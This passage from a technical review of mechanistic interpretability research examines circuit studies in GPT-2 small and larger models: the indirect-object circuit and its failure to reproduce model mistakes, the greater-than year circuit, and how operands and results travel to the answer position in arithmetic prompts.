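| Constants learned to match the model's output | 0.906 | 100.0% | 10.0% |

The faithfulness figures here are not on the same scale as the original 87%. Zhang and colleagues set 0 at the score of a model with an empty circuit and 1 at the score of the full model:

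$$\frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Under mean ablation, the circuit looks almost perfect by this measure, yet it gives the right answer on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong. Overall agreement hides this because the model's mistakes are so rare. By these figures, the circuit chooses the same name as the model on about 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always picks the name mentioned once would agree with the model on 99.1%, without explaining anything about how the model works.

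Switching from mean ablation to resampling lowers faithfulness from 0.956 to 0.644 for the same circuit and model. Agreement on mistakes rises to 40.6%, but much of the increase comes from the circuit becoming less reliable in general. The model's mistakes tend to have small margins, so Zhang and colleagues paired each one with a prompt that the model got right by a similar margin. In these pairs, the resampled circuit chose the giver 40.0% of the time when the model did and 28.7% of the time when the model did not. Under mean ablation, the figures were 14.8% and 5.1%. Close margins therefore do not explain why the circuit misses the model's mistakes.

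Automatically found circuits also show this gap. Three automated methods produced circuits for the same task that reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's mistakes under mean ablation, even though all three searched for circuits that matched the model's full output. A different hand-found circuit, for completing documentation in Python code, agreed with the small model it came from on 77.1% of correct answers and 35.8% of wrong ones.

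### What the circuit was missing

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the missing parts of the indirect-object circuit. They extended it step by step from 3,574 possible additions, each a head at a particular position. At each step, they used gradients to pick promising candidates and tested those exactly. A circuit scored higher for reproducing the model's mistakes and lower for losing correct answers or growing.

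The final extension added 63 head positions to the original 26. On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, it raised the share of the model's mistakes that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on correct answers fell from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's mistakes but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so agreement averaged over all prompts barely changed and would not have revealed either shift.

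Two controls suggest that the improvement isn't trivial. Random extensions with the same structure reproduced between 17% and 41% of the mistakes, with a median of 29%. Raising the giver's logit by a constant, which also makes mistakes more frequent, reproduced only 20% for the same loss on correct answers. The extension also helped under resampling, where agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% on mistakes and from 91.4% to 97.7% on correct answers. On another 5,200 prompts, however, the loss on correct answers was 0.85 percentage points, more than the half-point limit the researchers had set.

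They traced how the additions produced the 137 newly reproduced mistakes and found that most of the effect went through heads already in the circuit. For example, given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", the model prefers "Courtney". The additional heads bring in information about the object, "bone", which changes what the S-inhibition heads pass on about the repeated name. The name movers then attend more to "Courtney" and copy it. Patching only this altered signal into the queries of the original circuit's name movers made that circuit choose the wrong name on 120 of the 137 prompts.

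To check that the object was responsible, Zhang and colleagues replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with the corresponding information from a prompt that said "snack". This restored the right answer on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they repeated the experiment with the S-inhibition heads' outputs held fixed, 68 of those 107 prompts were no longer corrected. The word for the object therefore affects the choice of name, largely through the S-inhibition heads, but the experiment doesn't show which aspect of the object's meaning matters.

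There was also a smaller effect on the keys. Five heads in the first layer change the vector at the correct name, and MLPs then process the change. As a result, the name movers retrieve that name less strongly and the negative name movers retrieve it more strongly. Patching the altered keys at that position reproduced 35 of the 137 mistakes, and patching keys at other positions reproduced none.

Other evidence also suggests that failures depend on the object. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran GPT-2 small on 300 indirect-object prompts with eight different objects. It failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with "the keys" and on 19 of the other 255, or 7.5%. Across five random seeds, the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%. They used a broader definition of failure, which counted any next word other than the right name. The cause remains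 unknown. They found a direction in the activations that responds to cryptographic keys, but removing it did not restore the right answers.

The original study treated the objects as interchangeable and averaged over them, which hides any effect that one word has on only a few prompts.

### Whether a circuit has to explain mistakes

Some interpretability researchers would not count these results against the circuit. They want to know how a model succeeds at the task, and its mistakes may come from interference by unrelated parts. Requiring an account of everything that influences the output would also mean explaining every accidental interaction in a network with random weights, although such a network does nothing interesting. On this view, a circuit that gives the right answer where the model fails has separated the model's ability to do the task from the interference.

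This is a reasonable defence of the original work, which aimed to explain a high logit difference. But the mistakes that Zhang and colleagues traced do not look like noise, because they recur for particular reasons and run through the same S-inhibition heads and name movers as the correct answers, with somewhat different inputs to those heads. That makes them part of how the mechanism works, at least for the 137 cases studied. The standard also depends on what the explanation is for, since someone who wants to know when the model will fail needs a circuit that includes the failures.

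Including them, however, more than triples the number of head positions, from 26 to 89, and the extended circuit still fails to reproduce a quarter of the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing mistakes a necessary but not sufficient test of a circuit, since a circuit could match the model's answers for the wrong reasons.

### One circuit or several

Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates and both orders of the names (ABBA and BABA), and suspected that the model used slightly different circuits for different templates. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* gives a more exact answer by grouping traces of individual prompts by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the traces split into two groups by name order, with no clear grouping by wording. In Pythia-160M, the wording mattered more than the order of the names.

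The two orders differ mainly in the signals that reach name mover 9.9. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right name comes second, and four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", so head 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, this signal cannot identify it, and the model relies on vaguer cues about repeated or parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals from text examples where each signal was strong, so they are tentative.

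The same researchers tested mGPT, a multilingual model, on the task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The components were largely the same in every language, but some of the signals between them were specific to one language. Listing the heads in a circuit can therefore hide differences in how the model uses them.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested larger changes by writing seven variants of the indirect-object task that differed in complexity (two or three people), grammar (such as active or passive) or subject matter (such as names or single letters). They automatically found a circuit for each variant, keeping the top 5% of the model's connections. They then tested whether each circuit worked on another variant as well as that variant's own circuit did, allowing for random variation.

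| Model | Works in both directions | Works in one direction only | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The numbers count pairs of variants. In GPT-2 small, no two variants had circuits that each fully worked for the other. A circuit that transfers in one direction may contain the other variant's mechanism plus something extra, or the two may only overlap. The test also counts even a small shortfall as a failure if it exceeds random variation. Rai and colleagues did not use the hand-found circuit, so their test does not evaluate it directly. Still, the results make it unlikely that a circuit from one narrow set of sentences explains all the ways a model can pick the right name.

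A circuit can be highly faithful and still contain two separate mechanisms, so faithfulness would not reveal such a mixture. Rai and colleagues combined two unrelated tasks in one dataset, addition and a task about which object is in which box, and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. The combined circuit's faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Circuits found for each task alone scored 0.92 and 0.60 on their own task, but only −0.17 and 0.12 on each other's. Most of the combined circuit's connections also appeared in one or the other of these separate circuits.

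### Other tasks and other models

Sharing parts between tasks can also be a good sign, since a mechanism that the model reuses is not just a quirk of one sentence pattern. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compared the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 medium with the circuit for a second task, in which the prompt lists several objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. About 78% of the heads in the two circuits overlapped. The model's accuracy on the second task was only 49.6%, but adjusting four heads in the middle layers to act as they do in the indirect-object circuit raised it to 93.7%.

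Tigges and colleagues studied whether the mechanism persists through training and in larger models. They used the Pythia models, whose developers saved 154 versions of each during training. In models of different sizes, the heads that copy names, called name movers, appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models learned the task. The heads filling this role then changed as training continued. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, while other heads took over.

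The overall procedure was more stable than the individual heads. Tigges and colleagues measured three of its steps in models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters: how much the answer depended on the name-moving and copy-suppressing heads, how much those heads depended on the S-inhibition heads, and how much the S-inhibition heads depended on the induction and duplicate-token heads. For each step, they expressed the effect of disabling the relevant heads as a percentage of the effect of disabling everything that could feed that step. The percentages were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer, and they changed little for the rest of training.

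Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads, unlike the circuits in the larger models. The copy-suppression heads help in the Pythia models, where both names are already strong predictions and the heads push down the one that occurs more often. In GPT-2 small, they push down the correct name instead. All the Pythia models share an architecture and training data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be.

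Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, made that wider comparison by ignoring heads and studying the residual stream in GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. The aim was to find a "core", a small set of directions that can perform the task on its own. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in which of the two names was repeated.

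A core at END alone had 7 to 21 dimensions. Flipping the activations along it reversed the model's answer, but removing it left the behaviour mostly intact. Schiffman then added a second core at S2, the repeated name, and tested the pair on new sentences with new names. The score was the probability that a model favours a name more when it is the right answer than when it is the wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is a complete reversal.

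- Keeping only the two cores gave a score above 0.99.
- Flipping either core alone gave a score below 0.07.
- Removing both gave between 0.53 and 0.69, close to chance.

Getting these results took 16 to 143 dimensions in total, depending on the model, or 1.6% to 4.8% of the dimensions in its vectors. Keeping the behaviour took fewer dimensions (6 to 51) than disrupting it. This is consistent with the redundancy in the circuit found by hand, where the model still finds the answer after losing its main name movers.

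The positions and depths also fit the account found by hand. The cores at S2 lay between a quarter and a half of the way through the network, and those at END between 72% and 88%. In a 12-layer model, the first range is roughly where the duplicate-token and induction heads have finished marking the repeated name, and the second is roughly where the name movers select between the two names.

Schiffman then fitted a linear map from the state of the S2 core to that of the END core, without using any swapped activations. When Schiffman replaced the S2 core with the one from the partner prompt, the map predicted between 61% and 87% of the change at END. A map fitted on one model and translated into another model's coordinates predicted 60% of the change on average, compared with 77% for the second model's own map.

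This is the strongest evidence so far that quite different models share the route from the repeated name to the end of the sentence. It is weaker evidence for the 26 heads, since the cores show what information passes through two positions but not which heads write or read it, and those heads could differ between models.

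## How GPT-2 small picks a later year

The circuit for names ends by copying a word from the prompt. To continue "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", GPT-2 small instead has to favour numbers that are not in the prompt and that depend on the start year. Hanna and colleagues traced this behaviour mainly to seven attention heads and four MLPs. The heads bring the start year to the last position, and the MLPs there raise the scores of later years.

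### The task and its two scores

Let YY be the last two digits of the start year (32 in the example) and $p_y$ the probability that the model gives to the two-digit token *y*. The main score, the probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones, is then:

$$\text{probability difference} = \sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y$$

A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect score here without using the start year at all. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second score, which compares the years on either side of the start year:

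$$\text{cutoff sharpness} = p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$$

For 1732, cutoff sharpness is the probability of "33" minus the probability of "31". A model that always answers "99" would score 0 on nearly every prompt. Over 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small's probability difference averaged 81.7% (standard deviation 19.3%) and its cutoff sharpness averaged 6.0% (standard deviation 7.2%). The sharpness is low partly because GPT-2 small spreads its probability over many valid years, so no single year gets much.

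The team excluded some years because of how they are tokenized. It also dropped the first and last usable year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer. The remaining start years end in 02 to 98.

Within that range, the model's top prediction was a valid year on every prompt, and 98.6% of its top five predictions were valid. The probabilities drop about 15 to 20 years after the start year, probably because wars, dynasties and pilgrimages in the training text seldom last longer.

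### Searching backwards from the answer

On the counterfactual prompts, whose start year ends in 01, a component that normally raises the years after 32 will raise the years after 01, including 02 to 32, so patching it causes a large error. Hanna and colleagues applied path patching at the last position with 490 prompts, working back from the logits:

1. **Direct paths to the logits.** MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11 had the largest effects, followed by head 9.1.
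2. **Paths through MLP 11.** This MLP depends mostly on the other three.
3. **Paths through MLP 10.** MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11, so the team patched both routes together. MLPs 8 and 9 mattered most.
4. **Paths through MLP 9.** MLP 8 and head 9.1 mattered most.
5. **Paths through MLP 8.** Six heads stood out: 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

The paper's text lists 7.10 and 8.11 among these heads, but the captions of the plots that show their behaviour list 7.11 and 8.10 instead. The text is probably right, since another plot uses 7.10 as its example of a relevant head and an appendix describes 7.11 as outside the circuit. Head 8.10 is an S-inhibition head in the circuit for names, so the captions suggest an overlap between the two circuits that is probably not there.

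Heads 5.5 and 6.9 appear in both circuits. They are induction heads in the circuit for names, and that role fits the year prompts too. The final "17" appeared earlier in the prompt, followed by "32", so an induction head at the last position should attend to "32". The model could then find the start year without a mechanism specific to dates.

An appendix traces the circuit back to the input. The heads' values at the start year mattered most. Patching them with values from the 01 prompt ruined the circuit's performance, while patching the queries and keys reduced it by about 15%. MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 build those values from the token embedding.

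### From the start year to the years after it

The team used the logit lens to plot each component's output, with a row for each start year and a column for each predicted year. The plots for the heads and MLP 8 show a bright diagonal at the start year, and those for MLPs 9 and 10 show an upper triangle covering the years after it. MLP 11 raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year, which in effect limits how long the event can last.

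The test that revealed MLP 8's indirect effect also separates the direct and indirect effects of the other MLPs. The table shows how much the model's performance drops when values from the 01 prompt replace only an MLP's direct contribution to the logits, or only its contribution through later MLPs.

| Component | Drop from patching the direct route | Drop from patching the route through later MLPs |
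|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | not reported | none possible |

The MLPs influence the output more directly in later layers, and MLP 10's influence is mostly direct. The drops add up to well over 100% even without MLP 11, so they are not shares of one total. Damaging one MLP changes how much the others matter.

### The neurons of MLP 10

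Hanna and colleagues then patched the direct path from each of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons to the logits. Patching most of them had almost no effect. Each of the important neurons has a fixed pattern of effects on the output years, so none computes greater-than alone.

Several fixed patterns can add up to a changing one, however. Suppose that there are only four years and three neurons:

- Neuron A adds (−3, 1, 1, 1) to the scores of years 1 to 4 and is active for every start year.
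- Neuron B adds (0, −2, 1, 1) and is active from start year 2 onwards.
- Neuron C adds (0, 0, −3, 1) and is active only for start year 3.

| Start year | Active neurons | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | −3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | A, B, C | −3 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The sum is positive for every later year and negative for all the others.

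The real neurons are messier. One of the top ten raises late years for every start year. Another lowers all years when the start year falls in about the last decade of the century, where few valid answers remain. A third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for the rest. Summing the top ten gives a rough greater-than, and summing the top 100 or 200 gives a much cleaner one. Patching the ten as a group gave the same pattern as adding up their separate effects, so the result doesn't depend on the logit lens, which ignores the final rescaling.

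Dividing up MLP 10 differently gives a shorter description. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced it with a transcoder, a wider network trained to imitate the MLP with only a few units active at a time. These units, or features, are often easier to interpret than neurons. The important features in MLP 10 depended on earlier features through head 9.1, consistent with the original circuit. Three of them responded to start years in a certain range and raised the logits of the years that follow.

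Keeping a handful of transcoder features and deleting the rest preserved most of the model's score, while matching that score with neurons took many more of them. The advantage disappeared when the 24th feature was added, which raised all years about equally and damaged the result until the researchers removed it. The full transcoder did not reach the original model's performance, so its simpler description of the model is incomplete.

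### Is the circuit enough, and is it needed?

Hanna and colleagues tested whether the circuit is sufficient by feeding the 01 prompt to most of the model and the original prompt only along the circuit's paths. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's. Cutoff sharpness rose from 6% to 8%, which suggests that components outside the circuit normally make the cutoff less sharp. Extending the circuit back to the input tokens gave almost the same probability difference, 71.5%, and a sharpness of 10.5%.

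The reverse experiment fed the 01 prompt to the circuit and the original prompt to the rest of the model. The probability difference fell to −36.6%, so the model put more probability on wrong years than on right ones. A negative score makes sense, because a circuit given a start year of 01 would favour the years soon after it, most of which are too early for the original prompt.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports a similar result from a reimplementation of the circuit with 262 connections. The reimplemented circuit scored 72% on 100 of the prompts, compared with 84% for the full model. The paper also recovered part of the circuit automatically.

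Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, held the circuit to a much stricter standard. They used three tests:

- The circuit and the full model should outscore each other about equally often.
- Once the circuit is disabled, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- Every connection in the circuit should matter more than a random, irrelevant one.

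The greater-than circuit and the circuit for names both failed all three. Removing about half of the greater-than circuit's connections did not reduce its faithfulness. However, the circuit matched the model significantly better than random circuits did, even those with 90% of the model's connections.

The surplus connections may be only weak evidence about the original analysis. Shi and colleagues took their setup from the automated-discovery paper, whose version of the circuit connects every member of one group of components to every member of the next. Many of those connections are included by convention, without separate evidence for each. The failed independence test is harder to dismiss, because it means the rest of the model retains some information about the task.

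### The ordered number representation

The heads seem to pass on the start year in a form that preserves numerical order. Hanna and colleagues ran the model on 97 prompts, one for each start year, and used principal component analysis to project the vectors at the last position onto the two directions in which they vary most. In the input to MLP 8, the points lay in order of year, increasing clockwise. The output of head 7.10 showed the same order, but the output of head 7.8, which is not in the circuit, did not. The model's embeddings for two-digit numbers are already ordered, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster, so the heads mostly need to move this structure to the last position.

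The team tested whether the model uses this ordered layout to compare numbers. Removing the directions that the analysis had found hardly changed performance. The team then used LEACE, a method that erases everything a linear classifier could learn about a chosen property, to remove the start year from the heads' output. The probability difference fell only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

The 17-point drop is not negligible, but it is much smaller than the 118-point drop from feeding the circuit the wrong year. The MLPs evidently get most of the information they use in some other way, perhaps from a nonlinear encoding of the year. The plots therefore show an order in the model's vectors, but there is little evidence that the calculation depends on it.

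### Where the circuit carries over and where it misfires

A circuit for greater-than should work in other sentences too, so the team tested it on three other kinds of prompt where the model favours larger numbers, with a probability difference of at least 69%. For each kind, they patched everything outside the original circuit and measured how much of the model's performance remained.

| Prompt | Performance recovered |
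|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| A price range for a luxury item, from 17YY dollars to 17.. dollars | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

An appendix reports a recovery above 90% on prices. For the list of years, the model used the whole circuit plus MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11. Including these three components raised the recovery to 90.3%.

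GPT-2 small did poorly on some other prompts. After the falling sequence "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16", it split its probability about evenly between numbers above and below YY. After "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", it often predicted one more than the last number instead of continuing in steps of two. After "17YY is smaller than 17", where the greater-than circuit would have given a right answer, it always repeated YY, as an induction head alone would. On these prompts the model relied on an entirely different set of heads and MLPs.

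GPT-2 small also fails in the opposite way, by using the greater-than circuit where it gives the wrong answer. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", the model should predict an earlier year, but it predicts a later one. It makes the same mistake with "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7". In both cases, the circuit runs despite the words "ended" and "BC" and accounts for over 90% of the behaviour. Disabling parts of it improves the answers.

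When given short lists of random four-digit numbers from one century, GPT-2 small mostly continued with a number larger than the last entry. The team found that the greater-than circuit was responsible for this too. The share of smaller continuations grew with the length of the list and reached half at 20 numbers. The model seems to use the circuit almost by default for pairs of numbers that share their first digits. This would usually be right in ordinary text, where spans of years and ranges of prices run upwards.

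### Memorised years or a general ability

Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The circuit works in several contexts and takes its input from an ordered representation of numbers, which suggests a general mechanism. But they could not show that the order matters, and the model fails at similar tasks such as less-than. The circuit could be a lookup table, in which the heads pass on YY and the MLPs raise the scores of a memorised set of years. The wrong answers about when a war started would then come from using the table when no comparison is called for. They add that even this would be more than simple recall, since the model has to detect that a comparison is needed and find the number to compare with.

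*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a later re-analysis by the interpretability company Goodfire, partly supports the lookup reading. It used cross-layer transcoders, which extend transcoders by letting each feature write to all later layers. The researchers selected features on a single prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", then tested them on all start years.

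Some of the strongest features raised large numbers almost regardless of the start year. Others were very narrow. One was active only for start years 6 to 14 and raised the years from about 10 to 30, and another affected the output only when the start year was 11. Some features had no obvious link to greater-than, such as one that raised even numbers after odd start years and one that raised multiples of 5. Goodfire describes the picture as less clean than the original. The features were chosen on one prompt, which favours those that suit the year 1711, so features selected over many prompts might look more general.

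It may also be hard to tell a lookup table from a true comparison in this task, because there are only about a hundred two-digit tokens and a table covering all of them would give the same answers. The range-based features that Dunefsky and colleagues found are consistent with both.

GPT-2 small may also succeed at greater-than partly by counting up by one. Head 9.1 has the largest direct effect on the logits of any head in the greater-than circuit. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) identifies it as a successor head, which attends to a member of an ordered sequence and raises the logit of the next member, such as "33" after "32". This would help with greater-than because the successor of the start year is always a valid end year.

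### Comparing numbers in larger models

Work on larger models has found better evidence that ordered representations matter. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked three language models questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They found a few directions that encode the relevant number and changed the models' answers by altering the activations along them. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that Qwen, a family of open models, also uses linear number representations when it compares numbers, and notes that the GPT-2 study had not established such a causal role. These results concern other models and differently worded tasks, so they don't settle whether ordered representations matter in GPT-2 small.

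The components that make the comparison can differ too. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) studied six models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?", which the models answered with at least 98% accuracy. In Qwen2.5-3B, two attention heads in layer 24 wrote a signal at the last position that separated "Yes" from "No", and adding this signal artificially often flipped the answer. The other Qwen models had one or two heads that played a similar role. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the relevant information appeared earlier and was spread across many components.

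Bhardia and colleagues infer that the Qwen heads compute the comparison themselves, because the two answers did not separate in the vectors entering the layer. But they checked only the two main directions of variation, and the answer could already have been present in another. Their task also differs from the GPT-2 small task, since both numbers are in the prompt and the model picks one of two words. A model can do this by moving both numbers to the last position with attention heads and comparing them there, but to complete a sentence about a war it needs a separate score for each possible year.

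## How numbers reach the answer position in larger models

As with the year sentences, the answer to a sum usually appears nowhere in the prompt. To answer "How much is 11 plus 17?", a model has to bring 11, 17 and "plus" together at one token before an MLP can combine them. Stolfo and colleagues traced how this information moves in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA with extra training on arithmetic.

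### Measuring one block at one token

They used activation patching on whole blocks, one token at a time. A block is either all the attention heads in a layer or the layer's MLP. The two questions in a pair differ only in their numbers, such as "How much is 11 plus 17?" (28) and "How much is 14 plus 9?" (23). Patching a block's output from the first question into a run on the second can change the probabilities of both 28 and 23.

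They combined the two changes into one number, the indirect effect of the block *z*:

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}\right] - 1$$

Here $P$ is a probability before the patch and $P^*$ the same probability after it. The answer $r$ belongs to the question that supplied the patch (28), and $r'$ to the question the model is reading (23). Suppose the patch raises the probability of 28 from 2% to 10% and lowers that of 23 from 60% to 30%. The first term is 10 / 2 = 5, the second is 60 / 30 = 2, and the indirect effect is 7 / 2 − 1 = 2.5.

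Because the second term divides by the probability after the patch, halving the old answer's probability counts as much as doubling the new one's. Relative changes can make tiny shifts in probability look large, since a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% gives a first term of 10. When the researchers used differences in log probability instead, the same blocks stood out.

They averaged over 50 pairs of questions for each template and operation. Measuring one type of block throughout GPT-J took about 15 hours on one GPU.

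### The route in GPT-J

The MLP in the first layer had a large effect at the operand tokens, as expected, since those tokens differ between the two questions. At the last token, the attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20 had large effects. When the researchers kept the numbers but changed the operation, for example from "sum" to "product", the last-token blocks again had large effects, as did early MLPs at the word for the operation.

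This suggests that early MLPs process each number and the operation at their own token positions, attention moves that information to the last token, and later MLPs there add information about the result. But the experiment can't establish that the later MLPs do this. Changing the numbers also changes the answer, so a late MLP might matter because it still holds information about the operands rather than the result.

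### Same answer, different numbers

To separate the two possibilities, the researchers used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 plus 7 and 14 plus 18. Patching a block that carries operands should still have a large effect, because it brings in different operands, while patching a block that carries only the result should have almost none, because the result is 32 in both questions.

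With $r = r'$, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{IE}(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r)}{P^*(r)}\right] - 1,$$

which is zero if the patch changes nothing and positive if the answer's probability moves in either direction. A fall from 60% to 30% now scores only 0.25, so raw scores from the two experiments are not directly comparable. The researchers compared shares instead. They took the last-token MLPs in the second half of the network, added up log(IE + 1) for each, and divided by the same sum over all MLPs at all tokens.

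| Model | Late MLPs' share, answers differ | Late MLPs' share, same answer | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.2% | 4.4% | 89% |
| GPT-J, numbers written as words | 27.8% | 4.5% | 84% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2% | 5.8% | 87% |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1% | 7.5% | 79% |
| Goat | 33.5% | 7.4% | 78% |

The share falls sharply in every model. The LLaMA and Goat tests used only single-digit answers because the tokenizer splits longer numbers into digits. The attention blocks in GPT-J, by contrast, had much the same profile across layers in both experiments, with a peak at layer 13, as one would expect if they carry operands.

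When the two questions had different answers, the MLPs at layers 19 and 20 had the largest effects, but when the answers were the same, the largest remaining MLP effects were at layers 14 to 18. Patching layers 19 and 20 from a question with the same answer was more likely to correct a wrong prediction, while patching layers 14 to 17 was more likely to make a correct one wrong. The MLPs at layers 19 and 20 therefore seem to hold the result, and those just before them still depend on the particular numbers.

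### Is the route specific to arithmetic?

The researchers ran the same measurement on two tasks that need no calculation. In number retrieval, the prompt gives the number Paul has of each of two things and asks about one of them. GPT-J got 86.7% of these right, and the late MLPs' share of the effect was 8.7%. For facts, such as "Paris is the capital of", their share was 4.2%, and early MLPs at the subject ("Paris") had the largest effects. So the late MLPs matter far more for sums than for retrieving a number from the prompt.

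The tasks could still use the same parts of a layer to different degrees. At layer 19, the researchers separately patched each of the 4,096 numbers in the MLP's output vector, which they call neurons, and listed the 400 with the largest effects for each task. Two random lists of that size would share 9.8% of their entries on average. The lists for sums in digits and sums in words shared 50%, those for sums and number retrieval shared 22–23%, and those for sums and facts shared 9–10%. Retrieval overlaps with arithmetic at more than twice the chance rate, which fits partly separate circuits better than fully separate ones. The comparison ignores how large each effect was.

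### Training a model on three operands

Pythia 2.8B at first answered only 0.9% of three-operand questions correctly, and only its early layers at the operand tokens and its last layer stood out. About an hour of further training on such questions raised its accuracy to 39.7%. The middle-to-late MLPs at the last token also became important, as in the two-operand case, and their share of the total importance rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

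The same-answer control has a much weaker effect here. It cuts the share in the trained model by less than half, to 13.6%, compared with a cut of nearly 90% for GPT-J on two operands. The late MLPs may still be processing the operands in these harder questions, or the model, which was wrong most of the time, may not have a consistent method.

### From blocks to heads

Patching whole attention blocks does not show which heads carry the numbers. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, zeroed each of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads in turn and tested the model on 1,600 two-digit problems. The intact model's accuracy was 74.8%, and removing any one of 976 heads lowered it by at most 2 points. Removing a head lowered accuracy by 10 points or more in only three cases, and these heads were specialised. Removing head 17.22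 lowered accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%, while removing head 14.19 mainly affected division, lowering accuracy from 51.4% to 13.8%. The paper reports similar results for GPT-J.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, used path patching on LLaMA2-7B, with counterfactual prompts such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". Under 5% of heads mattered, mostly in layers 12 to 17. Some, such as head 13.11, attend to the numbers, and others, such as head 14.2, to the word or sign for the operation. MLPs had almost no direct effect on the answer until about layer 17. Removing the important heads also changed the model's answer on a sentence like those in the greater-than study. The model then continued "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172" with "3", the last digit of the start year, instead of "8".

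*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026) tested the larger GPT-NeoX-20B by replacing the attention output at the last token with the output from a prompt that differed in one number or in the operation. The replacement had the largest effect in layers 12 to 19. Putting the layer 14 output from a subtraction prompt into an addition prompt lowered the right answer's probability by more than 30%.

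They also looked for the operands with the logit lens. In 64% of cases, only one of the two operands became the top prediction after some attention block, although the model did well on these questions. They infer that the other operand arrives in a form the lens doesn't show. This weakens their explanation of why the model gets at most 12% of three-operand problems right. They argue that too few operands reach the last token, because the lens showed at most one operand in 62% of these problems, but the lens could equally have missed operands here.

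### Three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Llama-3-8B answers 99.4% of prompts of the form "A + B + C =" correctly. A natural way to do this would be to compute A + B at the token for B and add C later. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, found that the model doesn't need to. They looked for the least exchange between tokens that preserves the answer and arrived at a subgraph with three stages:

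1. **Waiting (layers 0 to 14).** No token receives any information about the particular numbers at other tokens.
2. **Transfer (layers 15 and 16).** The last token may attend to every earlier token. The others may attend only to themselves and to the marker that opens the text, which the model can't do without.
3. **Computation (layers 17 to 31).** The last token may also attend only to itself and that marker.

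The waiting-stage experiment replaced each token's vector after layer 14 with an average over prompts that have the same token in the same position but random numbers elsewhere. In "42 + 20 + 15 =", the vector at "15" becomes its average over prompts of the form "A + B + 15". The average keeps whatever the model computes about the type of prompt and removes information about the 42 and the 20.

Among prompts that the full model answers correctly, the score is the fraction that the subgraph also answers correctly. For three-number addition, the score was 0.995. It stayed high with up to 15 waiting layers and collapsed at 16. A high score also required at least two transfer layers.

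The result depends heavily on the kind of average. Four other ways of delaying the calculation, such as carrying the raw embeddings forward or letting each token attend only to itself, scored zero. The early layers therefore do necessary general processing, and the averages supply its results.

### Does the full model work this way?

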